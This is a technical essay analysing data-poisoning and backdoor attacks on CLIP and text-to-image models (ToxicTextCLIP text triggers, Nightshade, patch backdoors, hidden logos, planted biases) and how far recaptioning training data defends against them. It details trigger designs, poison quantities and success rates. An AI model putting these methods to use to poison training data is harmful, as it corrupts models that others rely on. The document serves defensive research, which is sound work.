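Suppose an attacker publishes twenty slightly different copies of one cat photo, each with a different caption about basketball. Even if all twenty survive the removal of duplicates, the captioner replaces their captions with twenty descriptions of a cat. The attack relied on many different captions teaching the model to associate the photo with basketball. The new captions teach it to associate the photo with cats instead, which if anything makes the model more reliable on that photo.

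The same goes for text-to-image models: pictures of cats that an attacker captioned as dogs become correctly captioned pictures of cats.

The outcome is less clear when the false caption is nearly right. If an attacker labels a poisonous mushroom as an edible one, a captioner that can't tell them apart may write "a brown mushroom on the forest floor". This removes the false name, but a model trained on the new caption won't learn the true name from this photo. A captioner that names a species could also give the same wrong name as the attacker.

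### A patch with the target's caption

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor by pairing 150 patched images with captions for the attacker's chosen class in a training set of 1 million pairs. Without a defense, the model assigned 78% of patched test images to that class.

To judge the effect of recaptioning, we also need to know how often captions mention the class anyway. Yao and colleagues found that in a million image-caption pairs from the web, more than half of the classes in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, had fewer than 30 captions that an attack could use. So 30 captions per million is a high estimate for a typical class. The table combines this figure with the 150 patched images and assumes that the attacker chose the images regardless of what they show.

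| | With the attacker's captions | After full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Captions about the target class, per million | 180 | 30 |
| Patched images with such a caption | 150 of 150 | 0.0045 of 150, on average |
| Chance of such a caption, given the patch | 100% | 0.003% |
| The same chance, relative to the whole dataset | about 5,600 times as high | equal |

CLIP learns from the probabilities in the last row. Before recaptioning, the patch almost perfectly predicts a caption about the target class. Afterwards, it doesn't help predict the class, because patched images show that class exactly as often as other images do. The attacker would have to plant about 33,000 patched images to expect even one with a caption about the target class, and planting more wouldn't help, because the probability of such a caption would still be the same with or without the patch.

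The calculation also assumes that the patch doesn't affect what the captioner writes about the rest of the picture. If the captioner mentions "a small colored square in the corner", the model learns to connect the patch with colored squares, an accurate and harmless association. But if the attacker pastes the patch only onto images that show the target class, the captioner will name that class every time, and the table no longer applies.

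### A swapped image

Full replacement also undoes the expired-domain attack. In Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues' apple example, a captioner run on the downloaded files would replace the 1,000 apple captions with descriptions of the substituted picture. The attacker would still have removed up to 1,000 genuine apple pictures from the data, but this does much less harm than teaching the model that something else is an apple.

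Replacing captions removes false ones only if the captioner describes the same file that goes into training. Suppose a research group publishes a list of image addresses with synthetic captions, and another developer downloads the images a year later. The captions describe the images as they were when the group ran its captioner, so anyone who has since bought one of the domains can serve a different image there and create a mismatched pair. A developer reusing such a list should recaption the images after downloading them, or at least check them against hashes of the originals.

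### ToxicTextCLIP and triggers made of words

Yao and colleagues argue that an attack is easier to hide in text than in images, because websites compress and crop pictures, which can damage a visual trigger, but usually leave text unchanged. This is a good argument when a pipeline trains on alt-text. Full replacement reverses the advantage, because it keeps the image and discards the original text.

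Their method, ToxicTextCLIP, addresses two weaknesses of attacks that reuse existing captions. Captions describe an object's surroundings as well as the object, and the surroundings may have little to do with the class that the attacker wants to suggest. Many classes also have too few captions to reuse. The method therefore begins by separating each caption's background from its subject. It tries deleting different words, up to a fixed number, and keeps the remainder *S* with the highest value of

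$$\mathrm{sim}(S, x) - \mathrm{sim}(S, Z)$$

where *x* is the caption's image and *Z* is the average representation of standard sentences about the class, such as "a photo of a basketball". The best remainder fits the image but has little to do with the class itself. For "a basketball on a kitchen table", it might be "on a kitchen table". The method then ranks captions by how well their backgrounds suit the class, so a caption that puts the basketball in a gym would probably rank above the one in the kitchen.

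To get more captions, a second model blends the representation of a high-ranking caption with that of its image and writes new captions from the blend. The method keeps the ones whose wording overlaps least. The resulting captions read more naturally than ordinary web text. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 409, compared with 755 for the original captions. A filter for odd wording would therefore tend to discard genuine captions first.

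For their main test of ToxicTextCLIP, Yao and colleagues chose 24 images, gave each a random false class, and added 35 false captions per image to 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack succeeded on 23 of the 24 images, while an earlier attack that reused existing captions succeeded on 15. Training with a defense called RoCLIP reduced ToxicTextCLIP's successes to 17, and CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the finished model on clean data, reduced them to 18.

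The same paper also tested text triggers. To make any search containing the rare string "zx" return boats, the researchers took 20 pictures of boats and gave each five captions about other things, adding "zx" to every caption. The attack raised the share of these searches with a boat as the top result from 0.38% to 92.66%. With the sentence "Please return high-quality results" as the trigger and 50 boat pictures, the share after the attack was 98.68%. This trigger seems more worrying, because a user might well type something similar without knowing about the attack.

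Full replacement should be most reliable against triggers of this kind, because it hardly matters whether the captioner describes the boats correctly. Even if it mistook half of them for buses, nothing would lead it to write "zx". The text encoder would never be trained on the trigger paired with a boat, so a search for "a red bus zx" would still be a search for a red bus, followed by a meaningless string.

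The attacker could try to bring the trigger back by printing it on the pictures, so that a boat with "zx" painted on its hull gets a caption containing both "boat" and "zx". The independence argument doesn't apply to this attack because it works through the image. Yao and colleagues tested only triggers in the captions.

They also point out that an attacker can use a public captioner such as BLIP to write captions for collected images before altering them. A caption that reads like a captioner's output is therefore no safer than any other web text. To trust a caption, the developer has to know that it came from their own run of the captioner.

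### Why reshuffling existing captions protects less

RoCLIP also separates images from their original captions, but it gives them other captions from the same dataset. During training, it keeps a pool of captions *P*, equal in size to 2% of the dataset. In every third epoch, it ignores each image's own caption and uses the one in the pool with the closest representation:

$$c_i = \arg\min_{a \in P}\, \lVert f(x_i) - g(a) \rVert, \qquad P \subset \{a_1,\dots,a_n\}$$

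Here *f* and *g* are the image and text encoders of the model being trained. Captions from each new batch enter the pool and the oldest ones drop out. Yang and colleagues designed the pool this way because poisoned pairs are out of place early in training. A normal photo of a deer is usually matched with another caption about deer. When they planted a deer photo with 15 captions about trucks, it was mostly matched with captions from the pool about something other than trucks.

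In their main test, RoCLIP reduced the targeted attack's success from 15 of 16 images (93.75%) to 2 (12.5%), and the backdoor's from 78% to zero. Later tests were less favorable. Besides Yao and colleagues' 70.83%, *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 56.25% for a targeted attack under RoCLIP, also on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. That test may have used more poison, but the paper gives the poisoned share for this attack as both 0.05% and 0.5%.

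Findings also differ on how much RoCLIP harms normal performance. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on ImageNet without further training fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, while classifiers trained on top of the model's image representations mostly improved. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested RoCLIP against the earlier caption-reuse attack. It lowered the attack's success by 20.76 percentage points and performance on the normal task by 58.99. RoCLIP often pairs an image with a caption that is only roughly right, and the damage may vary a lot with the task.

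Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the matching. RoCLIP summarizes an image as one list of numbers and a caption as another, and this can hide small inconsistencies. Their method, OTCCLIP, compares every region of the image with every token of the caption. It borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost, and calculates

$$M(x,a) = \min_{W} \sum_{u,v} W_{uv}\,(1 - S_{uv})$$

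where *S_uv* is the similarity between image region *u* and caption token *v*, and *W_uv* is how much of region *u* the method assigns to token *v*. The method must assign every region and every token in full. (The actual formula has an extra term that makes the minimum faster to compute.) Each image gets the caption in the pool with the smallest *M*, and additional training losses reduce the effect of poor matches.

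Under OTCCLIP, the targeted attack succeeded 6.25% of the time on one dataset and never on two others. None of the four image-trigger backdoors succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. Average accuracy across ten tasks rose from 10.35% for ordinary CLIP to 13.11%. These results beat RoCLIP's, but Zhang and colleagues' main tests did not include ToxicTextCLIP or any text triggers.

Both methods can use only captions from the dataset, and the attacker wrote some of those. If a dataset of a million pairs contained ToxicTextCLIP's 840 false captions and RoCLIP's pool held 2% of the dataset, about 17 false captions would be in the pool at any time. Matching could attach these captions, and any trigger words in them, to images the attacker never touched. A captioner that works from the image alone does not reuse captions from the dataset.

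RoCLIP also uses the model being trained to choose the captions. In the other two-thirds of epochs, it trains on the original pairs, so over 24 epochs the model sees each false caption with its intended image 16 times. If this repetition pulls a cat photo toward captions about basketball, the nearest caption in the pool may soon be about basketball too, and it could even be an accurate caption from someone else's photo. Matching would then reinforce the error. This may partly explain why so much of ToxicTextCLIP survived, although Yao and colleagues didn't test this. A captioner trained beforehand doesn't change as the new model learns.

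RoCLIP randomly deletes, swaps and replaces some caption words during training. This should often break up a trigger as short as "zx" but leave much of a whole sentence in place, which may explain why the single-word trigger's success rate fell from 92.66% to 48.21% under RoCLIP while the sentence trigger still worked 91.15% of the time. Full replacement discards both triggers along with the original caption.

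### How strong the evidence is

Wu and colleagues claim that captioners defeat dirty-label attacks and illustrate the claim with a diagram, but they did not test it. In their experiments with dirty-label poisons, they deliberately kept the false captions as a baseline for their own attack, so the poisons' success rates of 83% to 100% show how well false captions work when nobody replaces them.

One of their defense tests comes closer. Their own attack alters images so that the captioner describes them wrongly. As a defense, they gave the captioner a compressed or otherwise degraded copy of each image, then trained a text-to-image model on the undegraded image with the resulting caption. They counted the attack as successful when a generated picture did not show what the prompt described, which also happens about 9% of the time with a clean model.

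| Copy given to the captioner | Altered images with the attacker's caption | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% |

When every caption was right, the attacker's images did no measurable harm, even though they were still in the training data. This suggests that truthful captions are enough to neutralize mismatched images, at least for the four pairs of concepts tested. In the last row, the captioner resisted the attack on about three-quarters of the altered images, but the attack still worked more often than not, so a captioner has to resist more reliably than that to be a dependable defense.

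For CLIP, the best indirect evidence comes from a smaller RoCLIP experiment with 100,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues switched off the random editing of images and captions, leaving only the pool to protect the model. The targeted attack's success rate fell from 75% to zero and the backdoor's from 42.3% to 0.67%. The patched images were still in the data, so breaking their link with the false captions was apparently enough. However, random editing without the pool worked almost as well, reducing the rates to 12.5% and 0.33%, so these attacks may have been easy to disrupt.

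ToxicTextCLIP was harder to disrupt. Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, found 91.33% of its poisoned pairs. In a control experiment, removing only those pairs still left the attack with a success rate of 78.98%, whereas removing all of the poisoned pairs reduced it to 1.55%. Full replacement should bring the success rate close to 1.55%, because it removes every false caption without having to find any. It might do slightly better, since the images would stay in the data with accurate captions.

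*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers a more distant parallel. It describes a way to repair a backdoored model that answers questions about images. The method hides the parts of each training image that most influence the model, has the model write new answers, and fine-tunes the model on those answers instead of the poisoned ones. This removed the backdoor and preserved normal performance. It shows that newly generated text can undo a link between a trigger and a response, but the method also hides parts of the image, which recaptioning doesn't do, and it doesn't involve CLIP or web captions.

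Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a CLIP dataset with one of these attacks, replaces every caption and trains a model on the result. The conclusion that full replacement stops dirty-label poisons is therefore an inference, though a strong one. The pipeline replaces every caption, so the attacker's text can't reach the model. The tests above indirectly support the claim that correct captions then make the attacker's images harmless. The main uncertainty is how often a captioner wrongly describes images that an attacker chose to mislead it.

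Testing this inference directly would be cheap. Recaptioning the million pairs in Yao and colleagues' experiment would cost $600 at Microsoft's price, and they trained their models on four consumer graphics cards. If the inference is right, the targeted attack should fail on nearly all 24 images, and searches containing "zx" should return boats about as often as they did before the attack.

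## Altered images and image triggers that keep a truthful caption

Replacing every caption with an accurate one does not stop attacks that depend on accurate captions. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog so that a text-to-image model processes it as a cat. The model learns to associate the word "dog" with cats only if the caption says "dog". An accurate captioner will write that caption because the photo still looks like a dog.

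### Nightshade

Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade, the best-known attack of this kind, to help artists and companies deter developers from scraping their pictures without permission. They released it as an app, which people downloaded 250,000 times in five days. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge put the combined downloads of Nightshade and a related tool, Glaze, at almost nine million. Scraped datasets therefore probably already contain some Nightshade images.

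Nightshade exploits the difference between what a person sees in an image and the compressed version that a text-to-image model trains on. If *x* is a photo of a dog, *a* is a picture of a cat and *F* is the encoder that compresses them, the alteration δ satisfies

$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(a), \qquad \delta \text{ small enough that } x+\delta \text{ still looks like } x$$

A person looking at the training pair sees a dog with the caption "dog", but the network processes the altered image as something close to a cat. After training on enough such pairs, the network generates cats when users ask for dogs.

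Shan and colleagues needed about 100 altered images for Nightshade to work, compared with 500 to 1,000 when they simply mismatched pictures and captions. Ordinary photos of dogs vary a lot and so change the model in slightly different ways, whereas Nightshade's images all imitate typical pictures of the same thing. For models trained from scratch, the attacker needed altered images equal to about 2% of the number of clean images related to the concept.

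The damage also spreads to related words. With 100 altered images, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the concept itself and 76% on its closest neighbors, so a model poisoned on "dog" also often fails on "puppy" and "husky". An attack counts as successful when CLIP classifies the generated picture as something other than the prompted concept, which happens less than 8% of the time with clean models. Because of this spread, a recaptioned image still does harm if the captioner produces "husky" where the attacker expected "dog".

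### The recaptioning test

Shan and colleagues tested full replacement. They planted 300 altered images per attacked concept, then replaced every caption in the dataset with one generated by the captioner BLIP. They tested both a model trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions and SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model that they trained further on images from LAION. In both cases, the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. BLIP's captions for the altered images often named the attacked concept or a related one.

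Their explanation is that most captioners build on models trained, like CLIP, to match images with text, which mainly need to recognize what is in the picture. A text-to-image model's encoder has to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the picture, so it is probably more sensitive to fine detail. Altering that detail can therefore change the encoder's output a lot while hardly affecting the captioner.

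The Nightshade paper also reports a test of a filter that removes pairs when a model scores the text as a poor fit for the image. Set to discard 10% of clean data, the filter caught 89% of the crude mismatched pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's, and removing those lowered the attack's success by less than 4%. The CLIP-score check that many developers run after recaptioning would probably do no better, since an altered image of a dog captioned "dog" looks like a good match.

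The test used 300 altered images, about three times what Nightshade needs. When a different filter removed roughly half of them, the remaining 159 were still more than enough. BLIP could therefore have failed to name the concept in half of the altered images without much effect on the result. The test shows that enough of the new captions helped the attack, but we can't conclude that nearly all of them did. Recaptioning might do more to weaken an attack that used only 100 images.

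BLIP dates from 2022 and is much weaker than the captioners developers use now, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a newer one. A better captioner probably wouldn't help, though, because the attack depends on the caption correctly naming the dog, and a better captioner would do that more reliably. The caption would protect the model only if the alteration also caused the captioner to label the photo a cat. The text would then match what the network receives, and the pair would do little harm.

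Modern captions may also increase the number of poisoned images an attacker needs. A detailed caption mentions the dog in the background that the alt-text left out, so recaptioning increases the number of clean images associated with the word "dog". In the models trained on Conceptual Captions, the average concept had 2,260 related clean images, so at 2% the attacker would need about 45 poisoned ones. If detailed captions tripled the number of clean images and the 2% rule still held, the attacker would need about 135. This estimate is only an extrapolation from the earlier measurements, and 135 images is still not many.

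### Does the attacker need to know the model?

Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker has to know how the model being trained represents images, and that images altered for one model are likely to have little effect on others. If they are right, an artist who uses Nightshade without knowing which company will scrape the picture will probably have little effect on that company's model.

The measurements in the Nightshade paper are evidence against this prediction. Shan and colleagues used one of four models to alter 200 images per concept, then used those images to poison each of the four. The attack succeeded 87 to 96% of the time when the poisoned model was the one used to alter the images, and 72 to 90% of the time (83% on average) when it was a different one. Several people worked on both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups. The measurements should count for more than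 the prediction, at least for models of that generation.

Alterations may become less effective over time, however, because an image stays as the artist posted it while developers can switch to a new encoder each year. An alteration that worked against the encoders of 2023 may not work against the one in next year's model.

### Patches on genuine images of the target

An attacker can also pair a visible trigger with truthful captions. Replacing every caption breaks the link between a patch and the word "banana" when the patch is on random pictures. The link remains when the attacker pastes the patch only onto real photos of bananas, because the generated captions also mention bananas, and the patch predicts the word as well as it would with false captions.

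The backdoor should still be weaker, because the model can already predict the caption from the banana. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, similarly argued that an ordinary image classifier gains little from learning the patch if it can already recognize the object. When they restricted a standard patch attack to correctly labelled images, it exceeded 50% success on only one class, even at a poisoning rate of 25%.

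CLIP's loss shows how large the difference can be. For one image, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the image's own caption among all those in the batch. The strength with which training pulls the image *x* and its caption *t* together is

$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial \langle x,t\rangle}\right| = \frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

Suppose the model already recognizes bananas and gives the right caption a probability *p* of 0.9. The pull on a patched banana is then only 0.1/τ. For a patched truck captioned "banana", *p* is close to zero, so the pull is close to 1/τ, about ten times as strong. The patch is also the only thing in the truck photos that could account for the word.

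In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) compared attacks using truthful and false captions on CLIP models trained on Conceptual Captions. They pasted a patch onto 1,500 images whose own captions mentioned bananas, and the trained model labelled 83.58% of patched test images as bananas. With 1,500 false captions, the figure was 99.94%. With 75 false captions, it was 95.26%, still higher than the truthful attack achieved with twenty times as many images.

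Those models had a ResNet-50 image encoder. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the truthful attack did far worse on a transformer, which many current CLIP models use, so the 83.58% figure may overstate the threat to them. However, that comparison comes from one experiment.

Bananas may also be an unusually hard target, because the model sees many ordinary bananas and can learn the fruit without the patch. But Yao and colleagues' count of captions suggests that a typical ImageNet class has fewer than 30 usable examples in a million pairs. If an attacker posted 150 patched photos of such an object, five out of six pictures of it would have the patch. The model might then have trouble learning whether the word refers to the object or the patch. Nobody seems to have tested this, but rare objects may be at greater risk than the standard experiments indicate.

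These experiments used truthful web captions rather than generated ones, which could matter for stronger versions of the attack. Tsipras and colleagues made their attack work by altering the images slightly so that the object was harder to recognize, which led the model to rely on the trigger. In their setting, altering an image didn't change its label. With recaptioning, the captioner also has to recognize the object, or it won't write the word the attacker needs. The alteration must therefore hinder the model being trained but not the captioner, which is probably hard when the model is a CLIP model and the captioner also uses CLIP's image encoder.

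Truthful-label triggers have become much stronger on ordinary classifiers. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) added a faint pattern to 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, changing no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255 and leaving all labels unchanged. The attack succeeded 95.72% of the time. On 100 ImageNet classes, a somewhat stronger pattern on 0.4% of the images succeeded over 83% of the time. But the pattern alternates from one pixel to the next, so shrinking an image would average much of it away. Most web images are resized before training, so these results may not carry over to scraped data.

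*CBV* (2026) reports similar progress in attacking vision-language models. An earlier method with truthful text succeeded only 7 to 14% of the time across four models, while an attack with false text succeeded 88 to 94% of the time. The new method uses an image generator to make the poisoned pictures, and its success rate came close to that of the false-text attack. It targeted models that describe images and answer questions about them, not CLIP, but the result is a reason not to rely on truthful captions to keep triggers weak.

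Truthful captions also hide the poison from defenses that look for mismatched pairs. Bansal and colleagues tried a detector that found about 65% of their patched images with false captions but only 3 of the 1,500 with truthful ones. Other defenses don't depend on a mismatch. When Huang and colleagues filtered the training data with their own detector, the truthful attack's success fell from 95% to zero, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 17.1% to 16.7%.

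Bansal and colleagues also added a second training goal, which pulls each image and each caption toward its own edited copies. Training this way from the start cut the truthful-caption attack's success rate to 0.01% but left all three false-caption attacks above 88%. Recaptioning should have roughly the opposite strengths, so combining the two looks promising, though they didn't try it.

### FAIRP and accurate captions in a retrieval system

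More recent evidence comes from systems that look up information before answering a question. A retriever picks the most relevant records from a database of images with text, and a vision-language model uses them to answer. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a database that accepts only images and writes its own captions, much like full replacement. The model doesn't train on these records, so this is a parallel to data poisoning rather than an example of it.

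FAIRP alters irrelevant pictures so that the retriever ranks them as highly relevant to the question. These pictures displace the useful records, so the model has to answer using irrelevant pictures and accurate descriptions of them. Ju and colleagues added three altered images per question to a database of 481,782 records. They counted only questions that the model got wrong by itself and right with the clean database. The attack made the model get an average of 77.6% of these questions wrong. The average was 51.6% when one set of images was used for a whole category of questions.

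Qwen2-VL-7B, a considerably newer captioner than BLIP, mostly gave the altered images the same captions as the originals. The captions were identical in 67.5% of cases even when Ju and colleagues made no effort to preserve them, and in 89.8% when they also designed the alteration to keep the caption unchanged. Some of the other captions were probably accurate too, since a single different word counted as a change. This is the closest available substitute for repeating Nightshade's test with a newer captioner, and it suggests that an alteration aimed at one model often has little effect on another model's captions.

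Far fewer captions stayed identical when the same model served as retriever and captioner, only 1.8% with BLIP and 0.4% with a similar model called CoCa. This suggests a possible defense for training data. If the captioner shares its image encoder with the model being trained, an alteration aimed at that model may also change the caption. But an attacker who knows the captioner can design the alteration to preserve the caption. When Ju and colleagues did this, 73.2% of BLIP's captions and 79.4% of CoCa's stayed identical, and the attacks worked about as well as before.

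To find out how this is possible, they blurred one small area at a time in 1,000 images and measured how much each change affected retrieval and captioning. They then selected the 20% of areas that mattered most for each task. The two sets overlapped by 30.9%, compared with about 20% by chance. An attacker therefore has considerable room to disturb one task without disturbing the other.

The same paper gives direct evidence that false-text attacks fail when a system writes its own captions. Ju and colleagues adapted earlier attacks that rely on malicious text, then let the database replace that text. The attacks had a success rate of only 2.3%. Some altered images no longer ranked highly without the attacker's words. The system still retrieved others, but their captions contained nothing misleading.

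FAIRP also depends much more than Nightshade on the attacker knowing the target retriever. When Ju and colleagues tried a different retriever, altered images reached the top three results for only 3% of questions, so Wu and colleagues' objection holds well here. Ordinary image processing did less to stop the attack. Of 100 successful attacks, 93 to 96 still worked after mild compression, blurring or cropping, and 74 still worked after the images were shrunk and enlarged again.

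### Removing the alterations

A developer can't fix these images by improving the captions. Giving the captioner a degraded copy of each image, as Wu and colleagues did, would not stop Nightshade, because the captioner already describes the picture correctly and the harmful alteration is in the original image. The developer has to discard the altered image or train on a cleaned copy.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, showed that this can work. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures, so they could produce as many pairs of clean and altered images as they needed. They used these to train a network that ignores what a picture shows and outputs an estimate of the alteration alone. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the fact that such alterations are more regular than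 natural image content. LightShed flags an image if the estimate passes a threshold, then subtracts it:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

where δ̂ is the estimated alteration. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. If that rate held on web data, an attacker would have to post about 500,000 altered images for 100 to get through. Once LightShed has removed the alteration from a photo of a dog, the caption "dog" is correct for the network as well, and the pair is ordinary training data.

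LightShed learns from examples, so it works best against tools that the developer can obtain. Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognize several kinds of alteration, but the developer can't train it on a new method that an attacker keeps private. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) avoids the need for examples by running protected images through FLUX, a general-purpose image model, to remove the alterations. But a developer without a detector would have to process every training image this way, which would take much more computation, and would then be training on pictures that another model had partly redrawn.

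## Visual details that the new caption leaves out

Nightshade hides its harmful signal from human eyes, but an attacker can also add something visible, such as a brand's logo on a backpack, and rely on the caption not mentioning it. "A backpack on a sunny hill" is true with or without the logo, so recaptioning has nothing false to correct. The attack depends on the new caption leaving out the logo too.

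### How a detail attaches to words that don't name it

When a text-to-image model trains on a picture captioned "a backpack with a red logo", the words "red logo" help the network predict the red pixels. If the caption is only "a backpack", and many backpack pictures show the same red logo, the network reduces its error by predicting the logo whenever a caption contains "backpack". If the captions omit the logo and it appears in pictures of many different things, the network reduces its error by predicting it for any caption.

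In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn to add an object that its training captions never mention. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a novelty toy in many places and styles, with captions that left out the toy. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated from prompts for ordinary scenes, such as "a cozy campfire scene".

### Logos with and without a trigger

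To turn this into an attack, Jang and colleagues needed to add logos that people wouldn't notice. They trained an image generator to draw the logo, then had it lightly edit each training picture several times to see where the logo would naturally appear, perhaps on a shirt or a mug. A detector located the spot, and the generator repainted only that area of the original picture, matching its style. They left the captions unchanged. The average CLIP similarity between image and caption changed by only 0.008, so a filter based on that score would rarely flag the altered pictures.

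The researchers used eight invented logos and 3,000 pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. They fine-tuned SDXL on the pictures and counted how often the logo appeared in new ones. In some tests, they tied the logo to particular words, either by adding "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images only or by putting the logo only on images with "backpack" in the caption.

| Share of images with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
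|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Without a trigger, the attacker has to poison a large share of the dataset. That is feasible for the small datasets that people share online for fine-tuning, the scenario Jang and colleagues consider. It isn't feasible for a model trained on 700 million web images, where 25% would be 175 million.

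With a trigger phrase, the attack needs far fewer poisoned images. When the trigger was "4K, high quality", poisoning 5% of the images worked about as well as poisoning all of them without a trigger, probably because no clean caption contained the phrase, so every caption with the phrase came with a logo. That was also true at 1%, where the attack mostly failed, so the number of poisoned images matters too.

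Recaptioning should affect the two triggers differently. "4K, high quality" exists only in the text, so full replacement removes it. The captioner might call some pictures high quality, but it would do so for clean pictures too. The logo would still be in 5% of the images, but without a phrase of its own it would probably appear less often than the 10.5% measured when that share was five times as large. The backpack is in the picture, so the captioner will write "backpack", and the association survives unless the new caption also mentions the logo. Jang and colleagues didn't test recaptioning, so both predictions are inferences.

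The logo is visible in the picture, so this attack, unlike Nightshade, doesn't depend on how a particular encoder compresses images. When every training image had the logo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew it in 27.6% of new pictures and the newer model FLUX in 23.9%. A cleaning tool like LightShed, which looks for faint alterations, would presumably not remove the logo.

The logo can also spread from one model to another. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures generated by a poisoned one, and the second model also produced the logo. If half of the first model's pictures contained the logo, the effect was comparable to poisoning half of the second model's training data.

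### A planted bias

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) changed how a model depicts people by leaving details out of captions. The attacker picks two ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", and an attribute to plant, such as a bald head and a red tie. GPT-4 writes prompts that include both words and the attribute, and Midjourney generates the pictures. The attacker then deletes the attribute from the text, so a picture of a bald president in a red tie has a caption that mentions only a president writing. The attacker keeps only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3, the threshold LAION-400M's maintainers used, and about 78% of the pairs met it.

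The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on 400 of these pairs. They also included 400 ordinary pairs for each trigger word alone, to teach the model to add the attribute only when both words appear. They then generated 6,000 pictures from 300 varied prompts containing both words. The president was bald with a red tie in 64.6% of them, compared with 12.0% for a clean model. When "president" was the only trigger word in the prompt, the rates were 18.6% for the poisoned model and 8.5% for the clean one. A similar attack on Stable Diffusion 2 put a top hat on Einstein in 47.4% of pictures of him writing, up from 6.9%.

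These pictures match their prompts, so a user has no obvious reason to suspect anything. The attack costs $10 to $15, according to the paper's published version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025). When the researchers mixed the 400 poisoned pairs into datasets of up to 200,000 pairs, the planted attributes still appeared much more often than in pictures from a clean model. Further fine-tuning on as many as 50,000 clean pairs reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

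The bias survives recaptioning only if the captioner writes the trigger words, which depends on whether they describe something visible. A captioner can see that someone is writing, and most would recognize Einstein, but it is harder to see that someone is a president. Without strong hints, such as flags and an official-looking office, the new caption may be "a man in a suit writing a letter". The model would then learn to associate the red tie with men in suits who write letters. Such men are common in training data, so 400 poisoned pictures would have less influence, and a user who asked for a president might not get the planted attribute.

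### A short and a detailed caption of the same picture

Suppose one of the attacker's pictures shows Einstein in a café, wearing a top hat and writing a postcard. A captioner asked for a short caption might write:

> Einstein writing a postcard in a café.

Asked for more detail, it might write:

> Albert Einstein, in a black top hat and a grey coat, writes a postcard at a small round table by a café window.

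Both captions are accurate, but the short one leaves out the hat, just as the attacker's text it replaced did. The training data includes many pictures of Einstein without a hat and many of other people writing without one, so the combination of "Einstein" and "writing" predicts the hat best. The detailed caption includes "top hat", so the network learns little association between the hat and the other words.

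A longer caption would still help the attacker as much as the short one if it described the coat, the table and the window but left out the hat.

How reliably does the captioner have to name the hat? Naseh and colleagues counted 88 captions in LAION-400M that contained both "Einstein" and "writing", and none of the images showed a top hat. Suppose an attacker adds 400 pictures with the hat, and the captioner names it in 90% of them. Among the captions that mention Einstein writing but no hat, 40 now belong to pictures with a hat and 88 to pictures without one. A user who types "Einstein writing a letter" is asking for the kind of picture that goes with those 128 captions, and 31% of them show a hat. In general, if the attacker plants *N* pictures, *C* clean ones match the same words, and the captioner names the detail in a share *m* of the planted pictures, then

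$$\text{share showing the unnamed detail} = \frac{N(1-m)}{N(1-m)+C}$$

The table also gives the result for "president" and "writing", which appeared together in 1,005 captions. The calculation includes one image from this set that already showed a bald president in a red tie.

| Planted pictures whose caption names the detail | Einstein writing, top hat | President writing, bald with a red tie |
|---|---|---|
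| None | 82% | 29% |
| Half | 69% | 17% |
| 90% | 31% | 4% |
| 99% | 4% | 0.5% |

The captioner has to be more reliable for rarer subjects. These are shares of the training data, though, and a model doesn't reproduce them exactly. Jang and colleagues' model generated the logo in 10.5% of its pictures after training on data in which 25% of the images had it. Recaptioning would also change the counts of 88 and 1,005, which come from web captions.

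Training on both short and detailed captions, as many developers do, may undo much of the protection. If the detailed captions always mention the hat and the short ones never do, 82% of the short captions about Einstein writing are still paired with images that show a hat. Short prompts resemble these captions more than the detailed ones. The detailed captions might still help, since the same network learns from both, but it's unclear how much.

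### Evidence that naming a detail helps

Nobody appears to have tested detailed captions as a defense against either attack. The closest evidence comes from personalization, in which a user fine-tunes an image generator on a few photos of one subject, such as their dog, so that a rare word refers to it. The captions usually say little more than "a photo of a [rare word] dog". The same problem as with the unnamed logo can then arise without an attacker. If the dog is on the same green couch in every photo, the couch tends to appear in new pictures of the dog.

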